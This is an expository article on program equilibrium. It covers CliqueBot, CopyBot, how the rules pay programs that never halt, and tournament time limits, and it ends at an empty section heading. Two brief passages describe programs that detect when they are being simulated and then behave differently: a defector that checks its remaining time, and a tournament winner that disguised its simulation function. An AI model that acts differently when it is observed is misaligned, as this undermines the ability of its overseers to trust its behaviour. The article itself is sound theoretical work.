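# Modeling choices in program games and what program equilibrium assumes

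## Program games and the choices their definition leaves open

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the text of the other players' programs as input and then outputs an action on the player's behalf. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one while the others stay fixed. Researchers use program games to model software agents, smart contracts, and institutions whose rules outsiders can read. Some call the field open-source game theory.

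*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved a theorem about which payoffs such equilibria can produce. R. Preston McAfee had already described the setting in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard arrived at it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and Ariel Rubinstein discussed it in a 1998 book.

### The base game

Every program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game, whose actions the programs choose. A normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, and a payoff function uᵢ that assigns player i a number for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. A player may also choose a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, and payoffs are then expected payoffs.

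A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their own payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. For two players and a pair of actions (a₁, a₂), the condition on player 1 is

u₁(a₁, a₂) ≥ u₁(b, a₂) for every action b in A₁,

and player 2 has to satisfy the corresponding condition.

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Tennenholtz's version, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use (cooperate) or keep it private (defect). Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The standard payoffs, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also uses, are as follows, with player 1's first.

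| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each.

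### Programs in place of actions

Write p₁ and p₂ for the two submitted programs, and p₁(p₂) for the action that p₁ outputs when its input is the text of p₂. Player i receives

uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where uᵢ is still the payoff function of the base game. The players submit at the same time, so neither of them sees the other's program beforehand. Only the programs do any reading. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if

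u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) ≥ u₁(q(p₂), p₂(q)) for every program q that player 1 could submit,

and if the same holds for player 2. This is Nash's condition again, with programs standing where actions stood. But q occurs twice on the right-hand side. It determines player 1's action, and it is also the text that p₂ reads. A player who deviates in the base game faces the same opposing action as before. In the program game the opposing text stays the same, and the opposing action may change.

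Three simple programs show the effect. CooperateBot cooperates and DefectBot defects, whatever the opponent's text is. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This works because a program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare, a point Tennenholtz stresses with reference to John von Neumann's early work on computer design. CliqueBot only has to check whether two files match, so it doesn't need to work out what its opponent will do.

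If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player receives 3. If player 1 instead submits some other program q, player 2's CliqueBot finds a different text and defects, so player 1 gets 1 if q defects and 0 if q cooperates. A deviator receives at most 1 instead of 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate in a one-shot game.

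Two DefectBots also form an equilibrium. DefectBot defects whatever player 1 submits, so player 1 can get at most 1, which DefectBot already earns. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that if nobody randomises in a Nash equilibrium of the base game, replacing each action with the program that always plays it gives a program equilibrium. These programs ignore the opponent's code, so a player who deviates can gain no more than by deviating in the base game. Letting programs read each other's code therefore adds equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma without removing mutual defection, and the definition gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

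If the players could choose only among these three programs, the program game would be a three-by-three table:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| DefectBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

CooperateBot is not in any equilibrium here, because the player who submits it always does better by switching to DefectBot, which earns 4 instead of 3 against CooperateBot and 1 instead of 0 against DefectBot or CliqueBot. DefectBot against CliqueBot is not an equilibrium either, because the player with DefectBot could switch to CliqueBot and get 3 instead of 1. If players don't randomise, the only equilibria are the two pairs already described.

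CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. Oesterheld assumes that every program has access to its own source code, and adds that the results would hold without this assumption because a program can be written to reproduce itself. Howard printed an example in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions followed by the same lines stored as data. The program compares the first half of the opponent's listing line by line with the stored lines, then goes through the stored lines again with the word DATA in front of each to check the second half. Finally, it prints whether the two programs are the same.

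Howard also saw the weakness of this method. Adding a few spaces to a line and adjusting the stored copy to match produces a program that recognises itself but does not recognise the original. The two programs then defect against each other, although they differ in nothing that matters. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this sort extremely fragile, and much of the work since Tennenholtz aims to get cooperation without matching texts.

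### Which payoffs an equilibrium can have

CliqueBot's threat is to defect, and the threat works because defection holds the other player down to 1. For a general game the corresponding quantity is the punishment level, the lowest expected payoff to which the other players can hold a player who deviates. Its exact value depends on the model. In Tennenholtz's it is

vᵢ = min max uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where the minimum runs over the mixed strategies s₋ᵢ of the other players, who randomise independently of one another, and the maximum runs over player i's actions aᵢ. The others choose whatever hurts player i most, and player i then makes the best of it. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma vᵢ is 1 for both players.

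Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' strategies produces them. If player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 independently cooperates with probability y, their expected payoffs in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma are 1 − x + 3y and 1 − y + 3x. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. For example, if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 2/3, their expected payoffs are 2 and 10/3.

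Cooper and colleagues distinguish payoffs that are feasible in this way from those that are feasible only with correlation, where the players' random choices may depend on each other. The two sets of payoffs are the same in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma but differ in a game such as battle of the sexes, where two people want to meet but prefer different venues. The pair needs a common signal to alternate between venues without ever missing each other.

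Folk theorems for repeated games describe the payoffs that players can sustain by threatening later punishment. Tennenholtz's folk theorem is the counterpart for a base game played once. It shows that a combination of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible without correlation and gives every player at least the punishment level. The theorem covers any finite number of players and assumes a programming language in which every program halts.

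Payoffs of 2 and 10/3 are therefore possible in a program equilibrium, as are 3 each and 1 each. If player 2 cooperated only one time in four against a player 1 who always cooperates, player 1 would get 3/4. No program equilibrium could produce that, because player 1 can guarantee at least 1 by defecting.

### What the definition needs before it is a game

A program game is also a normal-form game, with programs as its actions. The comparison with Nash's condition makes sense only if every combination of programs has a payoff, because the condition covers every program q a player could submit. The cells of the three-by-three table were easy to fill in, but a general programming language gives infinitely many rows and columns, and filling in a cell means running two programs on each other's text and waiting for both to output an action.

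A program may never produce an output. Suppose player 1 submits a program that loops forever against CliqueBot. CliqueBot finishes and defects, but player 1's program has no output, so the payoffs are undefined and the inequality in the definition is neither true nor false. Whether two CliqueBots are in equilibrium then depends on the payoffs the rules assign when a program doesn't halt. If a player received 5 for submitting such a program, mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

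Duclaux and colleagues avoid undefined payoffs by admitting only a finite set of programs, each of which outputs an action against every other. Nash's existence theorem therefore applies directly, so every such program game has at least one equilibrium, possibly one in which the players randomise over programs. Cooper and colleagues instead leave the payoff undefined when programs fail to halt, and count as deviations only programs that halt against the other players' programs.

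Halting is the most obvious gap in the definition, but a complete model also requires four other choices.

- The programming language. Tennenholtz's has no loops, and for his proof it needs little more than a way to compare files. A richer language lets a program run its opponent or search for proofs about it, so that it can respond to how the other program behaves instead of how its author spelled it.
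- The payoff for programs that do not halt. Howard sets a time limit, and Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* has payoffs that shrink as the programs take longer. A careless rule can reward a player for never answering, or let a player escape punishment.
- The place of randomness. Tennenholtz's programs end by naming probabilities, and the computer then makes the draw; those of Cooper and colleagues read random numbers while they run, from a private or a shared source. A player could also toss a coin before choosing which program to submit, but the opponent's program would then read the result, which is fatal wherever a player needs to be unpredictable.
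- What each program observes. CliqueBot needs the opponent's entire text. Duclaux and colleagues let a program receive only a belief about which program it faces, and if that belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are back in the base game.
- How firmly a program binds the player who submitted it. Tennenholtz points out that the computer that runs the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select, and he assumes that the actions follow all the same. If a player could wait for two CliqueBots to output cooperation and then defect anyway, doing so would pay 4 instead of 3, and both players would have the incentive.

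## Tennenholtz's loop-free language, in which every program halts

Tennenholtz ensures that every program halts by using a language without loops. The computer goes through a program's instructions once, from top to bottom, and then stops. The language has no instruction for running another program or for reading part of a text, so a program can only test whether one whole file is identical to another.

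### What counts as a program

A program game must define which programs exist before anyone can check for an equilibrium. Tennenholtz defines them with a formal grammar, a finite set of rules for building strings of symbols. A string is a program if the rules can produce it. For a base game with two players and two actions, the instructions are as follows.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `DO(x, y)` | Chooses the first action with probability x and the second with probability y, and ends the program |
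| `X(i, j) := (x, y)` | Stores a pair of probabilities in the variable `X(i, j)` |
| `DO(X(i, j))` | Chooses an action with the stored probabilities, and ends the program |
| `IF … THEN … ELSE …` | Carries out one of two pieces of program, depending on a condition |
| `STOP` | Ends the program |

A condition compares two items using = or ≠. The items include the players' program texts, `P1` and `P2`, the text of the program that contains the condition, `MY_PROGRAM`, and the number of the player who submitted it, `MY_INDEX`. CliqueBot then takes one line:

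`IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1); STOP;`

The grammar also allows programs that finish without choosing an action, such as the single instruction `STOP`. Tennenholtz therefore requires every program to lead to a valid action whatever the other players submit. This is easy to check in the loop-free language by following every branch to see whether it ends in a `DO`. For example, `IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE STOP;` fails the check because it chooses an action only against its own copy. The rule makes it invalid against every opponent, including its copy. A player therefore can't punish an opponent by submitting a program that chooses no action.

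Tennenholtz allows a richer language as long as every program halts, and calls the matter straightforward. But this condition is hard to apply, because no algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether it will halt. If programs can run each other, whether one halts also depends on which others the rules allow.

An invalid program gives its author a very low payoff and every other player a very high one, both outside the range of the base game's payoffs. (The formula in Tennenholtz's footnote gives the author a high payoff too, which contradicts the wording just before it and is presumably a slip.) The low payoff means nobody gains by switching from a valid program to an invalid one. If an invalid program gave everyone the low payoff, two invalid programs would form an equilibrium, because neither player could escape it by switching alone. Under Tennenholtz's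 rule, either player could get the high payoff by switching to any valid program, so no equilibrium contains an invalid one.

Each player submits a single program, but that program may output a mixed action such as `DO(1/2, 1/2)`. The opponent's program can read these probabilities but not the result of the draw. The computer draws each player's action independently, which rules out payoffs that need a common signal.

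### Constants only

Suppose first that `DO` with fixed probabilities is the only instruction. A program is then a probability of cooperating, x for player 1 and y for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma is 1 − x + 3y, which falls as x rises, whatever y is. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, as in the base game.

The same holds for any base game. Choosing a constant program amounts to choosing a mixed strategy, so the equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the base game, including the mixed ones. They remain equilibria when the language grows, just as mutual defection does. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, every program game with a finite base game has an equilibrium in Tennenholtz's language, without players needing to randomise over programs.

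### Comparing the two texts

Once the language includes `IF` and the condition `P1 = P2`, two probabilities fully describe how a program plays, however long it is. The program cooperates with probability s when the two programs' texts match and with probability t when they differ.

If both players submit the same text, both cooperate with probability s and each gets 1 + 2s. If one player switches to a different text, the other cooperates with probability t, and the best switch is to a program that always defects, which earns 1 + 3t. The pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when 3t ≤ 2s. CliqueBot, with s = 1 and t = 0, easily meets this condition. A milder program that always cooperates with its copy and cooperates with everything else with probability 2/3 also meets it, since a player who switches to defection gets 3, the same as before.

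If the players submit different texts, either one can switch to a third text that always defects, and the opponent will still cooperate with probability t. So in any equilibrium where the texts differ, neither player ever cooperates, and both get 1.

A test for equal texts therefore adds every outcome in which the two players get the same payoff between 1 and 3. It doesn't add the unequal payoffs of 2 and 10/3 that Tennenholtz's folk theorem guarantees, because those require the players to cooperate with different probabilities. Two programs with the same text cooperate with the same probability, because the test has the same result in both. If the texts differ, both players defect.

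### Giving the players different roles

The missing piece is `MY_INDEX`, which lets a single text do different things depending on who submitted it. Both players can submit this program:

```
IF P1 ≠ P2 THEN DO(0, 1);
ELSE IF MY_INDEX = 1 THEN DO(1, 0);
ELSE DO(2/3, 1/3);
```

Player 1's copy always cooperates, and player 2's copy cooperates with probability 2/3. The players' expected payoffs are 2 and 10/3, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. The same construction works for any cooperation probabilities x and y that give both players at least 1. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other. At one edge of this range, player 1 always cooperates, player 2 cooperates with probability 1/3, and the payoffs are 1 and 11/3.

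In that borderline case, the computer's precision matters. Tennenholtz notes that a machine with k binary digits can represent a probability only to within 2⁻ᵏ, and leaves the details aside. With eight digits, 1/3 becomes either 85/256 or 86/256. The smaller value gives player 1 an expected payoff of 255/256, so defecting is better and the equilibrium disappears. The larger value gives slightly more than 1, and the equilibrium survives. On a real machine, the folk theorem holds up to a small error that shrinks as k grows.

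For n players, Tennenholtz's program begins by filling a table. The entry `X(i, i)` holds the action that player i should take if everyone complies, and `X(i, j)` holds the action that player j takes to help punish player i. The program then compares its own text with each other player's text in turn. At the first mismatch, say with player i, it plays the punishment for player i and stops. If it finds no mismatch, it plays the agreed action. When two players deviate at once, the others punish only the lower-numbered one. This doesn't affect the equilibrium, because Nash's condition considers only one player deviating at a time.

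A language could also assign roles by letting a program compare its opponent with a fixed text. Tennenholtz's grammar doesn't allow a program's text inside a condition, but other models do. In Duclaux and colleagues' formal language, a program can test whether its opponent is literally a particular named program. Howard describes two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises itself. If player 1 submits P and player 2 submits Q, they get 3 each, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. P and Q could instead specify different probabilities of cooperating, which produces the same unequal payoffs as `MY_INDEX`. But the players have to settle beforehand who submits which program, because two copies of P defect against each other.

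### How a program refers to its own text

P can't contain the full text of Q if Q contains the full text of P, because each text would have to be longer than the other. Similarly, CliqueBot can't contain a full quotation of itself. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by giving the program's own text a built-in name. With two players, the name is unnecessary because the computer already holds both files and can compare `P1` with `P2`.

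A language that can take texts apart doesn't need the built-in name. Howard's BASIC program instead uses a stored copy of its instructions. The instructions describe how to rebuild the rest of the listing from that copy, so the copy doesn't have to contain itself.

Kleene's recursion theorem implies that, for any computable rule that takes two program texts, there is a program that applies the rule to its own text and whatever text it receives. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the theorem to the rule "cooperate if the two texts are equal, otherwise defect" to show that CliqueBot exists.

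The two methods behave differently when someone edits a program. Suppose a player adds a redundant line to CliqueBot. If the program uses `MY_PROGRAM`, the name now refers to the new text, so the edited version and the original defect against each other and get 1 each. If the program stores a copy of its own text and the player forgets to update that copy, the edited version still compares its opponent with the original. It cooperates with the original, which defects because their texts differ, so the edited version gets 0 and the original gets 4. Nakayama calls such a program self-sacrificing. It computes the same function as CliqueBot and loses only because its text is different.

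### How much the exact text matters

Tennenholtz writes that the exact syntax is "not that important", provided the language has assignments, `IF` statements and comparisons. This is right about which payoffs are possible, because the arguments above used only these features, `MY_INDEX` and mixed actions, and any ordinary programming language can supply the last two.

It is not right about what happens when two particular players meet. Consider a player who writes CliqueBot with the test reversed:

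`IF P1 ≠ P2 THEN DO(0, 1); ELSE DO(1, 0);`

Against the usual version, the texts differ, so both programs defect. Each version is in equilibrium with its own copy, and the rules don't favour any one version. If the players choose at random among m versions of CliqueBot, their texts match with probability 1/m and each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2/m, or 1.2 for ten versions.

In Howard's terms, two programs that differ only by a few spaces belong to different "types", so a population could consist of many types, each cooperating only with itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of an added comment, and notes that a CliqueBot in C++ and one in Python would defect against each other. Tennenholtz rules out mismatches between languages by requiring one agreed language, but the reversed test shows that mismatches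 can still easily arise within a single language.

One fix is for a program to store a list of acceptable texts and cooperate with any opponent whose text is on it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) find this still brittle, because the programmer has to know the other texts in advance and include only those that will cooperate in return.

Another option is to accept texts that are merely similar. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes such programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written by large language models with instructions to analyse the opponent's code by keyword searches and other string operations. But programs with similar texts can behave very differently. Changing two digits in CliqueBot, so that `DO(1, 0)` becomes `DO(0, 1)`, gives a program that always defects, and its text is closer to CliqueBot's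 than the text with the reversed test is. Howard makes a related point with the green-beard effect, a hypothetical case in biology where a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic towards anyone who has the label. A mutant with the label but not the altruism can exploit the others. When programs compare exact texts, the label is the whole program, so any program with the label behaves the same way.

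Nakayama lets more programs cooperate without losing this protection. He starts from one program and adds redundant instructions that leave its behaviour unchanged. With two kinds of redundant instruction there are 2ⁿ ways to add n of them, and an algorithm can recognise all the results. Two programs are kin if they descend from the same program in this way. Nakayama proves that there is a program that cooperates with its kin and defects against everything else. All of its kin do the same, so the whole family cooperates, and an outsider gets at most 1 from any member. Separate families still defect against each other. A program that cooperated with members of every such family would be better, but it would have to recognise them by what they compute, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute.

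The most natural repair, cooperating if the opponent's program behaves like one's own, faces the same obstacle. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, note that no algorithm can check this in general. In Tennenholtz's language the check is possible, because each program reduces to a few probabilities. The computer could calculate these and treat the two versions of CliqueBot as equal, but this would have to be a rule of the game, since the programs can't do the check themselves. They would need to go through each other's texts piece by piece, and a general-purpose language that allows this no longer guarantees that every program halts.

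## Two programs that run each other: how to pay players whose programs never halt

In a general-purpose language, a program can run its opponent's program as well as read it. CopyBot does exactly that: it runs the opponent's program against itself and plays whatever that program plays. If q(p) is the action that program q plays against program p, then

CopyBot(q) = q(CopyBot).

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It also treats the usual CliqueBot and the one with the reversed test alike, because it responds only to their actions. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who faces CopyBot gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

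In an interview on the AXRP podcast (*49*, Filan 2026), Oesterheld compares CopyBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld notes that CopyBot works if the players submit their programs one after the other, because once player 1 has submitted it, player 2 can do no better than submit a program that cooperates with it.

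If both players submit CopyBot, neither program halts. Player 1's CopyBot runs player 2's, which runs a new copy of player 1's, and so on, with each copy waiting for the next to return an output.

### Why some pairs can never halt

A version of CopyBot can halt against its own copy and still fit the definition. The definition only requires the two actions to be equal, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet that requirement. For example, the program could recognise its own text and cooperate with it.

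OppositeBot runs the opponent's program against OppositeBot and plays the other action. If CopyBot and OppositeBot both halted against each other, then by definition CopyBot would play the same action as OppositeBot, while OppositeBot would play a different one from CopyBot. Both can't be true, so at least one of the programs never halts against the other.

This argument depends only on what the two programs are supposed to output, not on whether they run each other, search for proofs or use some other method. Any language that contains both CopyBot and OppositeBot also contains a pair of programs that doesn't halt. A language with CopyBot will normally have OppositeBot too, since swapping the two actions at the end of CopyBot produces it. Tennenholtz's loop-free language avoids the problem because it contains neither program.

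Adding an instruction that runs any program and returns "defect" if that program never halts can't fix this either. CopyBot and OppositeBot could both use it, so both would always halt, and the contradiction would return. The rules can assign a default action to a submitted program that never halts, but they can't let other programs look up that default while they run.

If the programs output probabilities of cooperating instead of actions, the two definitions no longer conflict, because x = y = 1/2 satisfies both x = y and y = 1 − x. Running the programs on each other still wouldn't find this solution. In the interview, Filan mentions reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs with access to the same device, and that may answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. He adds that whether mutual copying then works depends on the oracle.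 Two CopyBots only have to satisfy x = y, which holds for any shared probability of cooperating, so the oracle determines which probability they output.

### Assigning a payoff to programs that never halt

One way to define payoffs when two programs run each other forever is to assign a default action to any program that never halts. Oesterheld (2022) gives defection as an example. Another option is to give the player whose program never halts a payoff of 0.

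The following table gives a player's payoff for submitting various programs against CopyBot. Both players get the same payoff in each case, because CopyBot halts if and only if its opponent does, and then plays the same action.

| Program submitted against CopyBot | Never halting counts as defection | Never halting counts as cooperation | Never halting pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyBot | 1 | 3 | 0 |
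| OppositeBot | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A program that always loops forever | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If never halting counts as defection, two CopyBots get 1 each, just as two DefectBots do, but the pair of CopyBots isn't an equilibrium. A player who switches from CopyBot to CooperateBot gets 3, because the other player's CopyBot then halts and cooperates too. If never halting pays 0, the same switch raises the payoff from 0 to 3, and even switching to DefectBot raises it to 1.

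If never halting counts as cooperation, two CopyBots get 3 each, and this is an equilibrium. To check it, suppose player 1 switches to some program q that may randomise and may sometimes loop forever. Let x be the probability that q either cooperates with CopyBot or never halts. Player 1 then counts as cooperating with probability x. Player 2's CopyBot runs q separately, with new random numbers, so it also counts as cooperating with probability x. Player 1's expected payoff is

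1 − x + 3x = 1 + 2x,

which is at most 3. If both runs used the same random numbers, the two actions would always match. Player 1 would get 3 with probability x and 1 otherwise, which again comes to 1 + 2x. No switch helps, whether or not player 1 randomises.

The equilibrium isn't strict, because CooperateBot also gets 3 against CopyBot. A player could switch to CooperateBot without lowering their payoff, and the other player would then do better with DefectBot.

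Counting endless programs as cooperators also lets a defector exploit programs that are more careful than CopyBot. One such program first runs its opponent against DefectBot. If the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, the program defects to exploit it. Otherwise the program behaves like CopyBot. Two copies of this program run each other forever and get 3 each, and no program that always halts can get more than 3 against it.

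But a player could submit a trap program that loops forever against DefectBot and defects against everything else. The careful program gets stuck on its first test and counts as cooperating, so the trap earns 4. If never halting counted as defection, the trap would earn only 1. The trap doesn't work on CopyBot because CopyBot runs its opponent on the same input the opponent actually receives, so it gets stuck only when the opponent does.

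The rule that pays 0 to a player whose program never halts must also specify what the opponent gets if the opponent's program does halt. If both players get 0 whenever either program fails to halt, looping forever becomes a stronger punishment than defecting. Suppose both players submit the same program, which loops forever unless the two texts match. If they match, player 1's copy cooperates and player 2's copy cooperates with probability 1/6. Player 1 then expects 1/2 and player 2 expects 3 5/6. Defecting would normally guarantee player 1 at least 1, but here submitting any other text makes player 2's program loop, so player 1 gets 0. The punishment level has fallen from 1 to 0, and the pair is an equilibrium.

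A different rule prevents this. The player whose program never halts gets what a cooperator would have got, and the opponent gets what they would have got against a defector. Never halting is then always 1 point worse than defecting, and it harms the opponent no more than defecting does. Two CopyBots get 0 each under this rule, since each player gets the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector. Switching to CooperateBot still gives a player 3, so two CopyBots are not in equilibrium.

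### Admitting only programs that halt against one another

The rules can instead keep such pairs out of the game. Duclaux and colleagues do this with a finite "mutually halting" set of programs, in which each program must halt against every other and against its own copy. The set always includes the constant programs, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot. CliqueBot can join them, but CopyBot and OppositeBot cannot, because each runs forever against itself. Partly for this reason, Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length, which always halt.

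Mutual halting is a property of the whole set, so it doesn't settle which programs to admit. Take two programs that both cooperate with their own exact text:

- K copies the action of any other opponent.
- L plays the opposite of any other opponent's action.

K and L each halt against itself, against CooperateBot and against DefectBot. But they never halt against each other, for the same reason that CopyBot and OppositeBot don't. The designer of the game can admit K or L, but not both, and the choice changes the equilibria.

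| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| L | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If the set consists of CooperateBot, DefectBot and K, two copies of K are in equilibrium, because a player who switches to CooperateBot still gets 3 and one who switches to DefectBot gets 1. If L replaces K, two copies of L are not in equilibrium, because switching to DefectBot earns 4. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium without randomising. Both sets satisfy the definition, but mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the first.

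The set can't even contain two versions of K. If someone adds a space to K, the new version and the original no longer match, so each runs the other and neither halts. Howard's two programs that differed by a few spaces defected against each other and got 1 each, but here the rules have to exclude one version, although both do the same job. Someone also has to exclude it before the game starts, which is easy for a researcher with a short list of programs and hard for strangers who write their programs separately.

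Tennenholtz's validity rule would be harsher on CopyBot, which would earn its author the very low payoff even against CooperateBot, where it works perfectly.

### Leaving the payoff undefined

A modeler can also allow every program and leave some payoffs undefined, as Cooper and colleagues do. A deviation then counts only if it halts against the other players' programs. Since the programs use random numbers, "halts" means halting with probability 1.

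Two CopyBots have no payoffs under this rule, so they can't be an equilibrium. CopyBot can still be in an equilibrium with a different program. Suppose player 2 submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is exactly CopyBot's and defects otherwise. Both players get 3, and neither can gain by switching programs, because player 1 would get at most 1 and player 2 can get at most 3 against CopyBot.

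The rule changes what an equilibrium is. In an ordinary game, a player chooses from the same strategies whatever the others do, and Nash's condition covers all of them. Here, the programs that count as deviations for player 1 depend on which program player 2 submits. Player 2 can use this to make player 1's alternatives disappear. Suppose the two players submit the following programs:

- Player 1 submits CooperateBot.
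- Player 2 submits a program that defects if the opponent's text is exactly CooperateBot's and loops forever otherwise.

Player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 4. Player 1 would like to switch to DefectBot, but player 2's program loops forever against any text other than CooperateBot's, so no switch counts as a deviation. CooperateBot is then player 1's best response because it is the only program left to compare, and player 2 already has the highest payoff in the game. The pair satisfies the definition even though player 1 gets less than the punishment level of 1.

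The same trick supports any feasible payoffs. Both players submit a program that plays the agreed actions if the two texts match and loops forever if they don't. If either player deviates, the other's program never halts, so the equilibrium condition holds automatically. Tennenholtz's folk theorem then no longer has a lower limit on payoffs.

Leaving payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt has much the same effect as a severe payoff rule. Suppose that whenever any program fails to halt, every player gets less than the worst payoff in the base game. No player would then gain from a switch that stops the programs from halting, so only switches that halt could upset an equilibrium. A pair of programs that halts is therefore an equilibrium under this rule exactly when it is one under the definition of Cooper and colleagues. A program can threaten to loop forever and give every player the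 low payoff, and this threat doesn't reduce anyone's equilibrium payoff because it is never carried out in equilibrium.

When they consider simulation-based programs in general, Cooper and colleagues rule this out by also requiring the programs to "halt output independently". This means that the programs still halt if one of them, p, is replaced by any program that halts on every input on which p halts. Changing the action that a program outputs then can't make the others loop. The example with CooperateBot fails this condition because replacing CooperateBot with DefectBot, which also halts on every input, makes player 2's program loop.

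With this condition, a player can always switch to a program that ignores its input and plays the best reply to the others' punishment, and the others' programs must still halt. Every equilibrium therefore gives each player at least the punishment level, which is 1 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

K passes the test. It runs its opponent only once, so it halts against any program that halts against K, and two copies of K form an equilibrium in which each player gets 3. But if two players write K with different spacing, their programs run each other forever and neither player has a payoff. The definition guarantees that neither player would gain by switching from a matching pair, though it doesn't help players whose programs didn't match to begin with.

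One way to make CopyBot halt against its copies is to let it stop at random. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the resulting action. When the program plays against a copy of itself, the chain of runs almost surely ends when one program cooperates, and each program before it then cooperates too.

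### Time limits

A real tournament can't wait forever to find out whether a program halts, so it usually sets a time limit and assigns a fallback action to any program that hasn't answered by then. This differs from assigning a default action only to programs that never halt, because the time limit also applies to slow programs that would have finished.

Suppose every program has 1,000 steps, and the steps it spends running another program count towards its own limit. Two CopyBots use up all their steps. If the fallback is defection, they get 1 each, and a player who switches to CooperateBot still gets 3, since CopyBot can run such a short program within its limit. The result is the same as without the limit.

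If the fallback is cooperation, two CopyBots get 3 each, but this is no longer an equilibrium. A player can submit a program that counts to 995 and then defects. CopyBot needs a few steps to get started, plus at least as many steps as the program takes to run. If it needs ten steps to start, it reaches the limit before it sees the defection, so it cooperates. The slow defector finishes in time and gets 4, while CopyBot gets 0. Raising the limit doesn't help, since the defector can count for longer.

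The player could build a shorter timer into CopyBot, so that it runs its opponent for, say, 500 steps and then gives up. Against its own copy, this timer always runs out. Otherwise each program would finish running the other and then take a few more steps, so each would take longer than the other, which is impossible. CopyBot's move when it gives up therefore decides the outcome, and the player faces the same dilemma again. If CopyBot defects, two copies get 1 each. If it cooperates, they get 3 each, but a program that counts to 501 before defecting gets 4 against it.

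If programs could see how much time remained, CopyBot could cooperate whenever it had fewer than 50 steps left. A chain of copies would then end in cooperation, which would pass back up to the original programs in time. But a defector could also check the time remaining. It could defect when it had all 1,000 steps, since it would be playing for real, and cooperate when it had fewer, since it would be running inside CopyBot. So CopyBot's advantage depends on the opponent behaving the same way in both runs.

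Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes a tournament of short JavaScript programs that could read and run one another's code. A program that took more than one second to answer lost the whole tournament. This rule discourages stalling, but it also makes running an opponent risky, because the opponent's running time counts against the program that runs it. The organiser removed program 46 for simulating program 42, which finished with about 66 points. For the next tournament, the organiser promised to let programs run their opponents in a separate thread.

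The winner of the Manifold tournament simulated its opponents. It avoided an endless chain by giving the simulated opponent the text of a short tit-for-tat program instead of its own. An opponent that tried to simulate would run that short program, which runs no other program. The simulation therefore showed how the opponent would treat tit for tat. The winner played tit for tat if the opponent cooperated at first and would defect after being defected against. Otherwise it defected. Its author also wrote a replacement for the tournament's function for running programs, because some opponents checked for signs of that function to detect simulation.

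The winner scored 85 points, one more than each program would have scored if all 42 had always cooperated. This isn't strong evidence for simulation in the one-shot game, because each match lasted up to 100 rounds, which makes tit for tat possible, and several programs were written to cooperate only with particular entrants.

A time limit doesn't penalize steps taken before the deadline, so the slow defector loses nothing by counting to 995. Fortnow removes this advantage by making payoffs shrink the longer the programs run.

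## Fortnow's Turing machines, whose payoffs shrink with running time

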